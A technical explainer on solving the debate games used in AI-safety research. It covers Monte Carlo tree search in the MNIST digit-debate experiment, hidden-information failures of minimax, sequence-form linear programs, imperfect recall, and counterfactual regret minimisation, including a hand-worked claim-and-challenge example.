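The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move from a sample of possible continuations. Before each move, the search ran 10,000 rollouts, each with three steps:

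1. Starting from the current position, repeatedly pick the pixel with the highest selection score until the judge would have all four or six.
2. Get the judge's verdict on those pixels.
3. Add the verdict to the running average of every move on that line.

The debater then revealed the pixel that the search had tried most often. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, write the selection score as

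Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position before it. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, c sets how strongly, and P is a prior weight for each move. Irving and colleagues set c to 1 and gave every pixel the same P. In AlphaZero, a trained network supplies the weights.

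The table gives the percentage of debates the honest debater won. In the "precommit" column, the liar had to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed.

| Pixels | Who went first | No precommit | Precommit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 4 | Average | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| 6 | Average | 74.4 | 88.9 |

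When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge recognised 48.2% of digits from four pixels and 59.4% from six. Debate with precommitment raised its accuracy to 85.2% and 88.9% respectively.

Precommitment accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the choice was wrong. A liar who had been making a 3 look like an 8 could switch to 5 if the honest debater's pixels ruled out 8. Under these rules, an honest debater who went first won only 51.0% of four-pixel games, barely better than the judge did with random pixels. Irving and colleagues explain that a claim made in advance reduces the number of arguments the other side has to answer. In the game tree, the honest debater has to defend only the branch below one lie.

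The researchers still let the liar choose the best lie. They played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of those lies won. Because the search is partly random, nine attempts gave the liar nine chances of a lucky win, so they averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels was 87.7% instead of 88.9%.

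Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the ban on background pixels is the cause, because without it an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. A better solver would not remove this kind of error.

### Why the digit game is searchable, and why search is only approximate

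The digit game is short, each turn offers a limited number of moves, and each verdict takes one run of a small network. If a digit covers 100 pixels, there are about 94 million ways to reveal four of them in order. The judge ignores the order, so only about 3.9 million sets need a verdict, and an ordinary computer could solve the four-pixel game exactly. Alpha-beta would need only about 20,000 verdicts if it always tried the best move first. The six-pixel game has about 1.2 billion sets, so solving it exactly would take a lot of computation for one image and be impractical for thousands.

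Ten thousand rollouts cover very little of that. Spread evenly, they would try each of the 100 opening pixels 100 times, or about once for each possible reply. Beyond the second pixel, the search has to rely on whichever sequences of moves looked good early. Both debaters therefore played imperfectly. Either could have made the worse mistakes, so the win rate under optimal play could be higher or lower than 88.9%.

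For deeper games, the theoretical guarantees are weak. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) analyzes UCT, a common form of Monte Carlo tree search. UCT eventually follows only the best branch, but the time this takes can grow at least doubly exponentially with the depth of the tree. Orseau and Munos corrected the proofs and extended the result to the type of selection rule used in the digit experiment.

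Their example is a path with an exit at every step. The first exit gives almost the full reward, each later exit gives a little less, and only the end of the path gives the full reward. A search guided by averages keeps returning to the early exits. At depth 16, with c = 2 and equal weights, their formula implies that the search needs at least 2^128 rollouts (about 3 × 10^38) to reach the end for the first time. Reading every leaf of a binary tree of that depth would take 65,536 steps. The equivalent in a debate would be a line of argument that looks worse with every statement until the final statement wins the debate.

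This bound is for a worst case with only one player. Orseau and Munos point out that it would not apply to a search that never visits the same finished line twice. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that such results also don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a modest number of rollouts. The digit game is too shallow for the worst case to be a serious problem, but in longer debates it means that many rollouts alone are not evidence of near-optimal play.

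A later experiment in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* avoids the problem by making the game smaller. Each image has 36 cells and the judge sees four, so there are only 58,905 possible sets of revealed cells. The researchers computed the judge's output for every set and ran exact backward induction on all 10,000 test images. The first debater chose a digit to defend, and the second tried to lower the judge's score for it. On MNIST, the fixed judge recognised 60.6% of digits from random cells and 89.9% after a four-turn debate, and the first debater chose the true digit 95.3% of the time. Since the play was exact, the remaining errors must come from the judge and the rules.

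The experiment also shows that random selection is a weak baseline. Averaging the judge's output over all 58,905 sets of cells correctly identified 93.5% of the digits. Across six versions of three image collections, the accuracy of debate at full strength ranged from 4.0 percentage points below that of averaging to 1.8 above it. Debate did do better than a single agent choosing cells to support its own answer. That agent found the unusual sets of cells that fooled the judge, and it chose the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 points less often than the first debater. When the researchers trained the judges on the selected evidence, using a sampled version of the game tree, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over the single agent. So the exchange of arguments probably contributed less to the large gains in the 2018 experiment than the comparison with random pixels suggests.

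## Why hidden evidence defeats minimax, and the linear program that replaces it

Backward induction could find exact solutions to the digit debates because both debaters saw the whole image. If one debater has evidence that the other cannot see, the same method gives wrong answers, even in a debate of two moves. A linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, gives the right answers. The hard part is writing a debate as a linear program small enough to solve.

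### A debate about one hidden passage

Suppose Alice's answer depends on a passage that only she has read, and the passage supports her with probability ½. She can concede and lose 1, or claim that the passage supports her. If she claims support, Bob can accept or challenge. If he accepts, Alice gains 1. A challenge reveals the passage and doubles the stakes, so Alice gains 2 if the passage supports her and loses 2 if it does not.

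```
Does the passage support Alice?
├─ yes (probability 1/2)
│   ├─ Alice concedes ............... −1
│   └─ Alice claims support
│       ├─ Bob accepts .............. +1
│       └─ Bob challenges ........... +2
└─ no (probability 1/2)
    ├─ Alice concedes ............... −1
    └─ Alice claims support
        ├─ Bob accepts .............. +1
        └─ Bob challenges ........... −2
```

This claim-and-challenge debate resembles the bridge debate, except that Alice is now penalized for admitting that she has no support. It is also a small poker game in which a claim is a raise and a challenge is a call. *Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley, Urbancic and Walker, 2008) uses a game of this kind to teach students about bluffing. In the version on Veconlab, a University of Virginia site for classroom experiments, one player draws a high or low card, then raises or folds. In equilibrium, that player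 sometimes bluffs by raising with the low card.

If Bob had read the passage too, backward induction would solve the debate. He would accept a true claim, because he would lose 2 by challenging it and only 1 by accepting it, and he would challenge a false one. Alice would therefore claim support only when she had it. She would get +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the value of the game would be 0.

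### Why both debaters have to randomise

When Bob has not read the passage, his only decision is how to respond to a claim. If the passage supports Alice, she always claims support, because claiming earns her at least 1 and conceding loses 1. The two remaining unknowns are p, the probability that Alice claims support when she has none, and q, the probability that Bob challenges a claim.

As in the bridge debate with a hidden report, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both debaters must randomise in equilibrium. A player randomises only between moves that do equally well, which gives one equation for each unknown.

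Bob loses 1 if he accepts a claim. A fraction 1/(1 + p) of the claims he hears are true, so if he challenges, he loses on average

2 · 1/(1 + p) − 2 · p/(1 + p) = 2(1 − p)/(1 + p).

This equals 1 when p = 1/3. Without support, Alice gets −1 by conceding, and by claiming support she gets on average

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−2) = 1 − 3q.

This equals −1 when q = 2/3. So Alice makes a false claim one-third of the time when she has no support, and Bob challenges two-thirds of her claims. Alice averages ⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · 2 = 5/3 with a supporting passage and −1 without one. The value of the game is therefore ½ · 5/3 − ½ · 1 = 1/3.

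The equations set Alice's rate of false claims so that Bob is indifferent, and Bob's rate of challenges so that Alice is indifferent. As a result, Bob appears to play badly. Three in four claims are true, so three in four of his challenges fail, and he loses 2 on each. But if he challenged less often, Alice would gain by making more false claims.

The table shows Alice's average payoff if she follows a fixed plan instead.

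| Alice's plan | Bob accepts claims | Bob challenges claims | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only with support | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Always claim | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never claim | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Claim only without support | 0 | −1½ | −1½ |

Without randomising, Alice can guarantee only 0, and the best Bob can do is hold her to ½ by always challenging. If both randomise, Alice can guarantee 1/3, and Bob can keep her from getting more.

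Koller and Pfeffer (1995), in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, explain that predictable play gives the opponent information. An equilibrium strategy does no worse if the opponent knows it, as long as the random draws stay secret. They consider this especially important for computer programs, since an opponent might read the code or work out the strategy by testing it many times. A debater trained by self-play faces a similar risk because its opponent has many chances to learn its habits.

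### Where minimax goes wrong

One shortcut is to solve the debate separately for each thing the passage might say, as if both debaters could see it, and average the results. When there are too many possibilities, a solver can use a random sample of them, a method called perfect information Monte Carlo. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) credits Frank and Basin with showing that this method makes two kinds of error no matter how many possibilities it samples. Frank and Basin's *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996) uses bridge as its case study.

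The claim-and-challenge debate has only two possibilities, so a solver can run minimax on each. Minimax gives +1 when the passage supports Alice and −1 when it does not, which averages to 0, but the correct value is 1/3. The calculation assumes that Bob accepts true claims and challenges false ones, which he cannot do because both kinds of claim put him in the same information set. This error is called strategy fusion, in which the solver combines the best reply to each possibility into a strategy that the player cannot carry out.

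Strategy fusion can also lead a debater to choose a bad move. Suppose Bob can either end a debate with an argument that certainly wins, or continue and then say which of two pages contains an error. If he has not seen the pages, continuing is a gamble. But minimax finds a winning reply for each possible location of the error, so it rates both options as certain wins and may choose the gamble. Long and colleagues, whose own example has the same structure, note that this happens only when the best reply depends on the hidden facts and there is a safe alternative. Without the alternative, minimax would overrate Bob's chances but would not make him choose a worse move.

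Even if Bob must treat all claims alike, the method still fails because the solver also needs the probability that a claim is true. With the original probability of ½, Bob's expected loss is 0 if he challenges and 1 if he accepts, so the solver's policy is always to challenge. If the solver instead uses the minimax prediction that Alice never makes false claims, its policy is always to accept. Alice can gain ½ against the first policy and 1 against the second, whereas Bob could have held her to 1/3.

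The correct answer depends on a part of the tree where Bob never moves. Suppose that conceding costs Alice k instead of 1. Her indifference condition becomes 1 − 3q = −k, so

q = (1 + k)/3.

If conceding carries no penalty, Bob should challenge only one claim in three, even though nothing that can happen after a claim has changed. Removing the penalty makes false claims less tempting, so he needs fewer challenges to deter them. Frank and Basin call this non-locality, meaning that the value of a position can depend on what the opponent would have gained by making a different move earlier.

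Long and colleagues give another example, in which the player who knows the hidden fact can win immediately in one of two cases. The opponent gets to move only in the other case, so getting a turn reveals which case it is. Minimax does not use this information and picks a move at random. A debater could draw the same kind of inference from an opponent's failure to produce a document that would have settled the debate.

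Despite these errors, the method plays some games very well. Ginsberg's bridge program GIB got most of its strength from it, and by 2001 he claimed that GIB was the strongest in the world. In the card game Skat, Long and colleagues examined 3,000 positions that were still undecided with three tricks left. The method lost 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a solution computed by counterfactual regret minimisation. Only about 15% of games are still undecided at that stage, so the loss averaged over all deals is about 0.06 points, too little to affect most tournaments. Skat has three players, so the comparison solution was not guaranteed to be optimal.

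To explain the success, Long and colleagues generated artificial two-player games and tested the method against equilibrium play. It did worst when the last move often decided the result. They also varied how quickly each player's uncertainty shrinks. In bridge or Skat, every card played reveals something, while in poker the private cards stay hidden until the end. A debate in which each side reads out another verified quotation every turn is more like bridge. The claim-and-challenge debate is more like poker, because the passage is revealed only when the debate is over. Its last move also has a large effect on the result.

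More recent work still treats strategy fusion as a problem. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) extends the method so that it waits longer before treating the hidden information as known.

### Why the full table of strategies is too large

The classical way to solve a game with hidden information is to list every pure strategy of each player in a payoff table, then use a linear program to find the best probabilities for the rows and columns. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) traces the connection between games and linear programming to von Neumann and Dantzig in the late 1940s. For the claim-and-challenge debate, this method needs only the table above, which has four rows for Alice and two columns for Bob.

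The table grows much faster than the game tree. A player's number of pure strategies is the product of the number of moves at each of that player's information sets. If Alice could receive any one of 20 passages, and could either claim or concede for each, she would have 2^20 pure strategies, or about a million, while the game tree would have only 60 leaves.

Game theorists can shorten the table by merging plans that differ only at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out. If a plan has Alice concede on her first turn, for example, the move it lists for her second turn has no effect. But merging does not help with the 20 passages, because chance decides which one she sees. Von Stengel calls such information sets parallel. They arise whenever a player learns something about an earlier move by chance or by the opponent, so private evidence creates many of them.

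Most of the million plans are redundant for another reason. Alice's payoff depends only on how often she claims support with each passage, which takes 20 numbers to describe. The full table also records which choices go together, such as whether she would bluff with passage 3 on the same occasions as with passage 7, but this doesn't affect her payoff because she only ever sees one passage.

### Sequences and realisation weights

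The sequence form lists each player's sequences instead of their complete plans, which keeps only the information that affects payoffs. A sequence is the player's own moves on the way from the start of the game to some position. The list includes the empty sequence, which applies before the player has moved.

In the claim-and-challenge debate, Alice has five sequences:

- the empty sequence;
- claim with support;
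- concede with support;
- claim without support;
- concede without support.

Bob has three sequences: the empty sequence, accept and challenge. With perfect recall, a player reaches every position in one of their information sets by the same sequence of their own moves, so the last move identifies the sequence. A player therefore never has more sequences than the game tree has positions.

Each sequence has a realisation weight, which is the product of the probabilities with which the player makes the moves in it. It is the chance of playing the whole sequence if chance and the opponent do their part. The empty sequence has a weight of 1. Write a, b, c and d for the weights of Alice's other four sequences, in the order above, and r and s for the weights of accept and challenge. The weights must satisfy

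```
a + b = 1        (Alice has support)
c + d = 1        (Alice has no support)
r + s = 1        (Bob has heard a claim)
```

and none of them can be negative. Alice's four weights add up to 2, because they describe what she would do in two separate situations.

In longer debates, the constraints require the weight entering each information set to equal the total weight leaving it. Suppose Alice's false claim of support has weight 1/3, and after a challenge she can either explain the passage or stay silent. If she explains a quarter of the time, the sequence ending in an explanation has weight 1/12 and the one ending in silence has weight 1/4, which add up to 1/3. Dividing 1/12 by 1/3 recovers the probability of explaining.

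The solver uses realisation weights instead of move probabilities because probabilities would make the problem nonlinear. The chance of reaching a leaf through two of Alice's moves depends on the product of their probabilities, and a linear program cannot multiply variables. A realisation weight represents that product as a single variable. Von Stengel shows that any weights satisfying the flow constraints correspond to a strategy, so optimising over weights is equivalent to optimising over strategies.

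The payoff matrix has a row for each of Alice's sequences and a column for each of Bob's. Each leaf contributes its payoff multiplied by the probability of the chance moves leading to it. If a pair of sequences does not lead to a leaf, its entry is zero, shown here as a blank.

| | Bob's empty sequence | Accept | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's empty sequence | | | |
| Claim with support | | ½ | 1 |
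| Concede with support | −½ | | |
| Claim without support | | ½ | −1 |
| Concede without support | −½ | | |

The concessions are in the first column because Bob has not moved when Alice concedes. Her expected payoff is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by its two weights. The matrix has at most one nonzero entry for each leaf, so in a large game almost all the entries are zero, and storing only the nonzero ones saves a great deal of memory.

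### The linear program and its dual

Alice wants the weights that give her the highest payoff against Bob's best response. Let w be what debates with a claim contribute to her average payoff, and v her average payoff overall. Her problem is

```
maximise   v
subject to v ≤ w − ½b − ½d      (add the cost of conceding)
           w ≤ ½a + ½c          (Bob accepts)
           w ≤ a − c            (Bob challenges)
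           a + b = 1
           c + d = 1
           a, b, c, d ≥ 0
```

Bob's two options each set an upper limit on w. He will choose the option with the lower limit, so Alice cannot count on more than that. She should always claim when she has support, so a = 1 and b = 0. The limits are then ½ + ½c and 1 − c, which are equal when c = 1/3. This gives w = 2/3, d = 2/3, and v = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, the same as before.

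Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual is Bob's problem of minimising the payoff Alice can get. Let u₁ be the contribution to her average payoff from debates where she has support, and u₂ the contribution from the others.

```
minimise   u₁ + u₂
subject to u₁ ≥ ½r + s          (Alice claims with support)
           u₁ ≥ −½              (Alice concedes with support)
           u₂ ≥ ½r − s          (Alice claims without support)
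           u₂ ≥ −½              (Alice concedes without support)
           r + s = 1
           r, s ≥ 0
```

With r = 1/3 and s = 2/3, u₁ can be as low as 5/6 and u₂ as low as −½, so the lowest total is 1/3. Alice's two options without support give the same limit, as the indifference condition requires.

Any strategy for Alice gives a lower bound on the value of the game, and any strategy for Bob gives an upper bound. Suppose Alice can guarantee herself 0.25 by making false claims a quarter of the time, and Bob can hold her to 0.4 by challenging 60% of claims. The value then lies between 0.25 and 0.4, which we know without solving the game. The two bounds are equal at the optimum, and equal bounds prove that both strategies are optimal. Standard linear programming software usually finds both strategies at once.

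In the general form, let A be the payoff matrix, x Alice's weights and y Bob's. The flow constraints are Ex = e for Alice and Fy = f for Bob, where e and f each have a 1 as their first entry and zeros elsewhere.

```
Alice: maximise fᵀv   subject to Ex = e,  Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx,  x ≥ 0
Bob:   minimise eᵀu   subject to Fy = f,  Eᵀu ≥ Ay,   y ≥ 0
```

Here u and v are lists of variables. Each list has one variable for the start of the game and one for each information set of the player whose response it describes. In the claim-and-challenge debate, E has three rows and five columns, and F has two rows and three columns. Counterfactual regret minimisation approaches the same equilibrium through repeated play, without building these matrices.

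### What the theorem guarantees

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in 1994 that, for any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the optimal strategies are the solutions of a linear program whose size grows linearly with the game tree. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so a solver can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

Each condition rules out some debates. A judge who adapts to the debaters is a third player, so the theorem no longer applies. Payoffs may also not sum to zero, as when a developer gives a larger reward for defending a wrong answer. Von Stengel shows that the sequence form still gives a compact problem in that case, but it is no longer a linear program. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen point out in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that computing an equilibrium is then PPAD-hard even without chance moves, which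 means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The theorem also assumes that someone can write down the tree, with the judge's verdict at every leaf. A linear program that grows in proportion to the tree is still enormous if the tree contains every possible text.

The idea is older than the 1994 paper. Von Stengel credits Romanovskii with proving the zero-sum result in 1962, and Yanovskaya with weakening the requirement of perfect recall in 1970. He writes that English-speaking researchers had overlooked both until recently. Selten described strategies by sequences in 1988, but not for computation. In 1992 Koller and Megiddo gave a polynomial-time algorithm that used sequences for only one player and complete strategies for the other. This can produce exponentially many inequalities, so their algorithm generates them only as needed. Using sequences for both players makes that step unnecessary.

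Koller and Pfeffer built the first practical implementation, in a system called Gala. A user describes the rules of a game in a short program, and Gala constructs the tree with its information sets and computes the optimal probabilities for each decision. In tests on several games, the running time grew as a small polynomial in the size of the tree, a large improvement on the full table.

### What happens when a debater forgets

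The efficient method requires perfect recall. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is NP-hard without perfect recall, and Hansen and colleagues showed that this is true even with one player and no chance moves.

Their proof shows why forgetting makes the problem hard. It encodes a logic puzzle in which the player must assign true or false to variables so that every clause is satisfied. In the game, the player must give values for the three variables in one clause, but has forgotten which clause it is. The player must therefore treat each variable the same way wherever it appears, so playing perfectly requires solving the whole puzzle. A debater faces a similar problem when it must answer questions consistently across separate conversations without seeing its other answers.

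Hansen and colleagues also give a small game that no linear program of this kind could solve. A player chooses left or right three times but cannot remember how often it has already chosen. Going left every time costs 2, going right every time costs 1, and any mixture costs nothing. If p is the probability of going left, the expected payoff is

−2p³ − (1 − p)³,

which is highest at p = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational solution if it has one at all, so it could not produce this number. The formula also contains cubes, because the same probability applies three times on one path through the tree. This is the multiplication of variables that realisation weights avoid when players remember their moves.

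Some kinds of forgetting are less harmful. *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) discusses A-loss recall, where any confusion traces back to a player forgetting one of its own earlier actions. The player still remembers what it learned from chance. If Bob's context window drops some of his own statements in this way while Alice remembers everything, a solver can still compute Alice's best guaranteed payoff in polynomial time, but computing Bob's is NP-hard.

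Gimbert and colleagues prove that any game can be converted into an equivalent one with A-loss recall, as long as players never forget whether they have already faced the current decision. The converted game may be exponentially larger, so the conversion does not remove the difficulty. They also note that a team whose members cannot share information is equivalent to a single player with imperfect recall. A developer would create such a team by assigning each turn of a debate to a separate copy of a model and showing each copy only part of the record.

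### Why a fixed strategy can be harder to find

A developer might prefer debaters that do not randomise, because their behaviour is easier to reproduce and inspect. Ruling out randomisation would reduce what Alice can guarantee in the claim-and-challenge debate from 1/3 to 0, and it can also make the computation harder. Hansen and colleagues cite a proof by Blair and others that finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard in games with chance moves, even if the game is zero-sum and both players have perfect recall. Deciding whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists is also NP-hard.

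An optimal pure strategy is harder to compute than an optimal mixed one, even though pure strategies are simpler. In the linear program, a pure strategy is a solution in which every realisation weight is 0 or 1. A solver can move smoothly through fractional weights towards the optimum, but requiring whole numbers turns the task into an integer program, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve those in general.

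Chance moves make the difference. Without them, Hansen and colleagues can find the best pure strategy in time linear in the size of the tree. They give the opponent full sight of the game and work backwards from the leaves, choosing at each of Alice's information sets the move whose worst result across all positions in the set is best. Full sight gives the opponent no extra advantage, because an opponent who knows Alice's fixed plan can already predict every move she will make.

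This argument fails when a chance event is hidden, because Bob can know Alice's plan without knowing what the passage says. If Alice always claims support, Bob can hold her average to −½ when he has read the passage, by challenging only the false claims, but only to 0 when he has not. The linear-time method therefore suits debates in which the only hidden information is a statement that the other side has already chosen, such as debates with simultaneous rounds and a fixed judge. Even there it finds only the best fixed plan, which can guarantee less than randomising does, as in Alice's earlier choice between cost and safety.

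The problem remains hard even when one side holds all the private evidence. *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* (2024) cites a later result by Frank and Basin that finding the best pure strategy is NP-complete in games modelled on bridge, where one player has incomplete information and the opponent sees everything.

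## Solving the same debate by minimising regret

The linear program computes both debaters' optimal strategies at once. A solver can also approach them gradually by having Alice and Bob play the claim-and-challenge debate many times, with each shifting after every round towards the moves that would have scored higher. In the basic version of this method, their strategies may never converge, but their average strategies approach the linear program's solution, a false-claim rate of 1/3 for Alice and a challenge rate of 2/3 for Bob.

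### Regret matching

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by a fixed alternative. Suppose Bob hears ten claims, six of them true, and accepts them all, which costs him 10. If he had challenged them all, he would have lost 12 on the true claims and won 8 on the false ones, for a net loss of 4. His regret is 6, or 0.6 per claim. Over T rounds,

average regret = (best total from any one fixed strategy − total actually received) / T,

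where the fixed strategy faces the same opponent strategies that the player faced.

In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell published regret matching, a simple way to keep regret low. For each move, the player keeps a running total of how much better that move would have done than the mixture it used. In the next round, it plays each move with a probability proportional to that move's total, counting negative totals as zero. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of ¾, ¼ and 0. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly. With |A| moves and payoffs that span a range Δ, the average regret after T rounds is at most Δ√|A|/√T, whatever the opponent does. The rule has no step size to tune, and doubling all the payoffs doesn't change the probabilities.

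### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Let u be Alice's average payoff over T rounds, and suppose that each debater's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned Alice more than u + ε on average against the strategies Bob used. Her payoff is linear in Bob's realisation weights, so a fixed strategy earns the same against his average strategy as it would have earned on average against the strategies he used. Alice therefore cannot earn more than u + ε against Bob's average strategy.

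Because the game is zero-sum, Bob's average payoff is −u, and the same argument shows that Alice's average strategy guarantees her at least u − ε. The two limits are at most 2ε apart, so neither debater can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy while the other keeps theirs. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) shows that the distance between the two limits, called the duality gap, exactly equals the sum of the two players' average regrets.

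The average must be of realisation weights, not move probabilities. Suppose Alice always makes a false claim in one round and never explains it when challenged. In another round, she makes a false claim one time in ten and always explains it when challenged. Her average strategy explains a challenged false claim with probability 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Averaging the two explanation rates directly would give 50%, which gives too much weight to the round in which she seldom made the claim.

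### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching needs a list of alternatives, and a full list of pure strategies becomes too long as the game grows. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) presents counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which avoids this list by running a separate copy of regret matching at each information set.

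Each copy needs a payoff for every move at its own information set. CFR uses the counterfactual value, which for Alice at information set I is

v(I) = Σ P(chance and Bob play to I) · P(play goes from I to z) · payoff at z,

summed over all the leaves z that play can reach from I. If I contains several positions, the first probability is the one for the position on the way to z. The formula leaves out the probability that Alice herself plays to I, as if she had been trying to get there. Otherwise she would stop learning at any information set that her current strategy avoids, even if the set would be worth reaching with better play.

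One iteration goes as follows.

1. Walk through the game tree with both current strategies and compute the counterfactual value of every move at every information set.
2. At each information set, subtract the value of the current mixture from the value of each move, and add the difference to that move's total regret.
3. Add the current strategy to the running average, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching the information set.
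4. Use regret matching on the new totals to choose the next strategy.

The solver begins with uniform play and returns the average strategies at the end.

Treating the decisions separately is safe because the regrets add up. Suppose Alice can explain the passage after a challenge. Her regret from the first claim onwards is at most her regret for the choice between claiming and conceding, plus her regret for the later choice between explaining and staying silent. With perfect recall, the information sets that follow one move never overlap with those that follow another, so the solver can repeat this step down the tree without counting any set twice. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. If a player has |I| of them, with at most |A| moves at each, its average regret is therefore at most

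Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T.

Halving the error can take four times as many iterations, and so can doubling the number of information sets. In poker experiments, however, the number of iterations grew only in proportion to the number of information sets.

### Two iterations by hand

In the first iteration, both debaters in the claim-and-challenge debate choose each move half the time. If Alice has no support, claiming earns her 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−2) = −0.5 on average. She has no support half the time, so the counterfactual value of claiming is −0.25, compared with −0.5 for conceding. Her current mixture of the two moves has a value of −0.375, so her regret is +0.125 for claiming and −0.125 for conceding. The table shows the same calculation for every move, with Bob's values from his own point of view.

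| Move | Value, iteration 1 | Regret, iteration 1 | Value, iteration 2 | Regret, iteration 2 | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice claims with support | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Alice concedes with support | −0.5 | −0.625 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.125 |
| Alice claims without support | −0.25 | 0.125 | −1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Alice concedes without support | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
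| Bob accepts | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1.25 |
| Bob challenges | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the first iteration, only one move at each information set has a positive regret total, so in the second iteration Alice claims support whatever the passage says, and Bob challenges every claim. Each false claim now loses her 2, which raises the regret total for conceding without support. Her totals when the passage gives no support become 0.125 for claiming and 0.375 for conceding, so her rate of false claims falls to 0.125/0.5 = ¼. Bob still challenges every claim.

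Each debater moves only once, so the weights in step 3 are all 1 and the average is an ordinary mean.

| Iteration | False claims, current | False claims, average | Challenges, current | Challenges, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
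| 50 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The current strategies swing between extremes while the averages approach 1/3 and 2/3. After 100 iterations, Alice's average strategy guarantees her at least 0.283 and Bob's limits her to at most 0.335, so the true value of 1/3 lies between these bounds. The gap of about 0.051 equals the sum of their average regrets, as expected.

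The theoretical bound is much looser. Payoffs range from −2 to 2, Alice has two information sets and Bob has one, so their two bounds add up to about 17/√T. After 100 iterations that is 1.7, roughly 33 times the actual gap, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 from the bound would need 2.88 million iterations. Measuring the gap during the run therefore makes more sense than using the bound to choose the number of iterations.

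### Making each iteration cheaper

Basic CFR visits the whole tree in every iteration. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot et al., 2009) introduces Monte Carlo CFR, a family of algorithms that visit only a random part of the tree in each iteration. They divide each payoff by the probability of sampling it, which keeps the expected regrets the same. The paper proposes two main versions.

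In external sampling, the solver draws the chance events and the opponent's moves at random but tries all of the player's own moves. To update Alice, it would draw one passage and one reply from Bob, then compare claiming with conceding. On a version of the card game Goofspiel with 98 million positions, an iteration took 150 milliseconds, compared with 110 seconds for basic CFR. With 95% confidence, the regret bound is about 7.3 times that of basic CFR, so external sampling could need 54 times as many iterations. Even then, the run would finish about 14 times faster.

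In outcome sampling, the solver plays out a single debate per iteration and updates only the information sets that the debate passes through. An iteration on the same game took 150 microseconds. The bound is looser by a further factor of 1/δ, where δ is the lowest probability with which the solver samples any relevant leaf, so the method can need many more iterations. It needs only one verdict per iteration, which is its advantage for debate. It can also learn against an opponent whose move probabilities are unknown, as long as it can observe their play.

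### Making each iteration count for more

The hand-worked run shows one reason basic CFR is slow. By the end of iteration 20, Bob's total regret for accepting claims was −5.06. From iteration 21, Alice made false claims less than a third of the time, so accepting was the better reply. But Bob kept challenging every claim until iteration 31, because his total for accepting first had to rise above zero. CFR+, which Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative totals to zero after each update, so a player returns to a move as soon as it becomes a better choice. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compares the two methods on four games played on 3×3 boards. After 512 iterations, CFR+ had 7 to 33 times lower exploitability in three of them, and both methods had essentially solved the fourth.

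CFR+ also updates the debaters in turn, so Bob responds to the strategy Alice has just adopted rather than her previous one. Alternating the updates often makes CFR ten to a hundred times faster, according to *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026). The speedup remains largely unexplained. The popular explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect prediction, but when Li and Huang gave a predictive method the same information on a family of 2×2 games, its duality gap was still 5 to 154 times larger than with alternating updates.

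Discounted CFR gives early iterations less weight, both in the regrets and in the average strategy. In the example, Alice concedes half the time in the first iteration even when she has support, and this mistake stays in a plain average throughout the run. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (2024) discounts the early iterations more heavily at first and then gradually reduces the discount. The change takes fewer than 15 lines of code, and the paper claims it often speeds up convergence by orders of magnitude, though the advantage may shrink in larger games.

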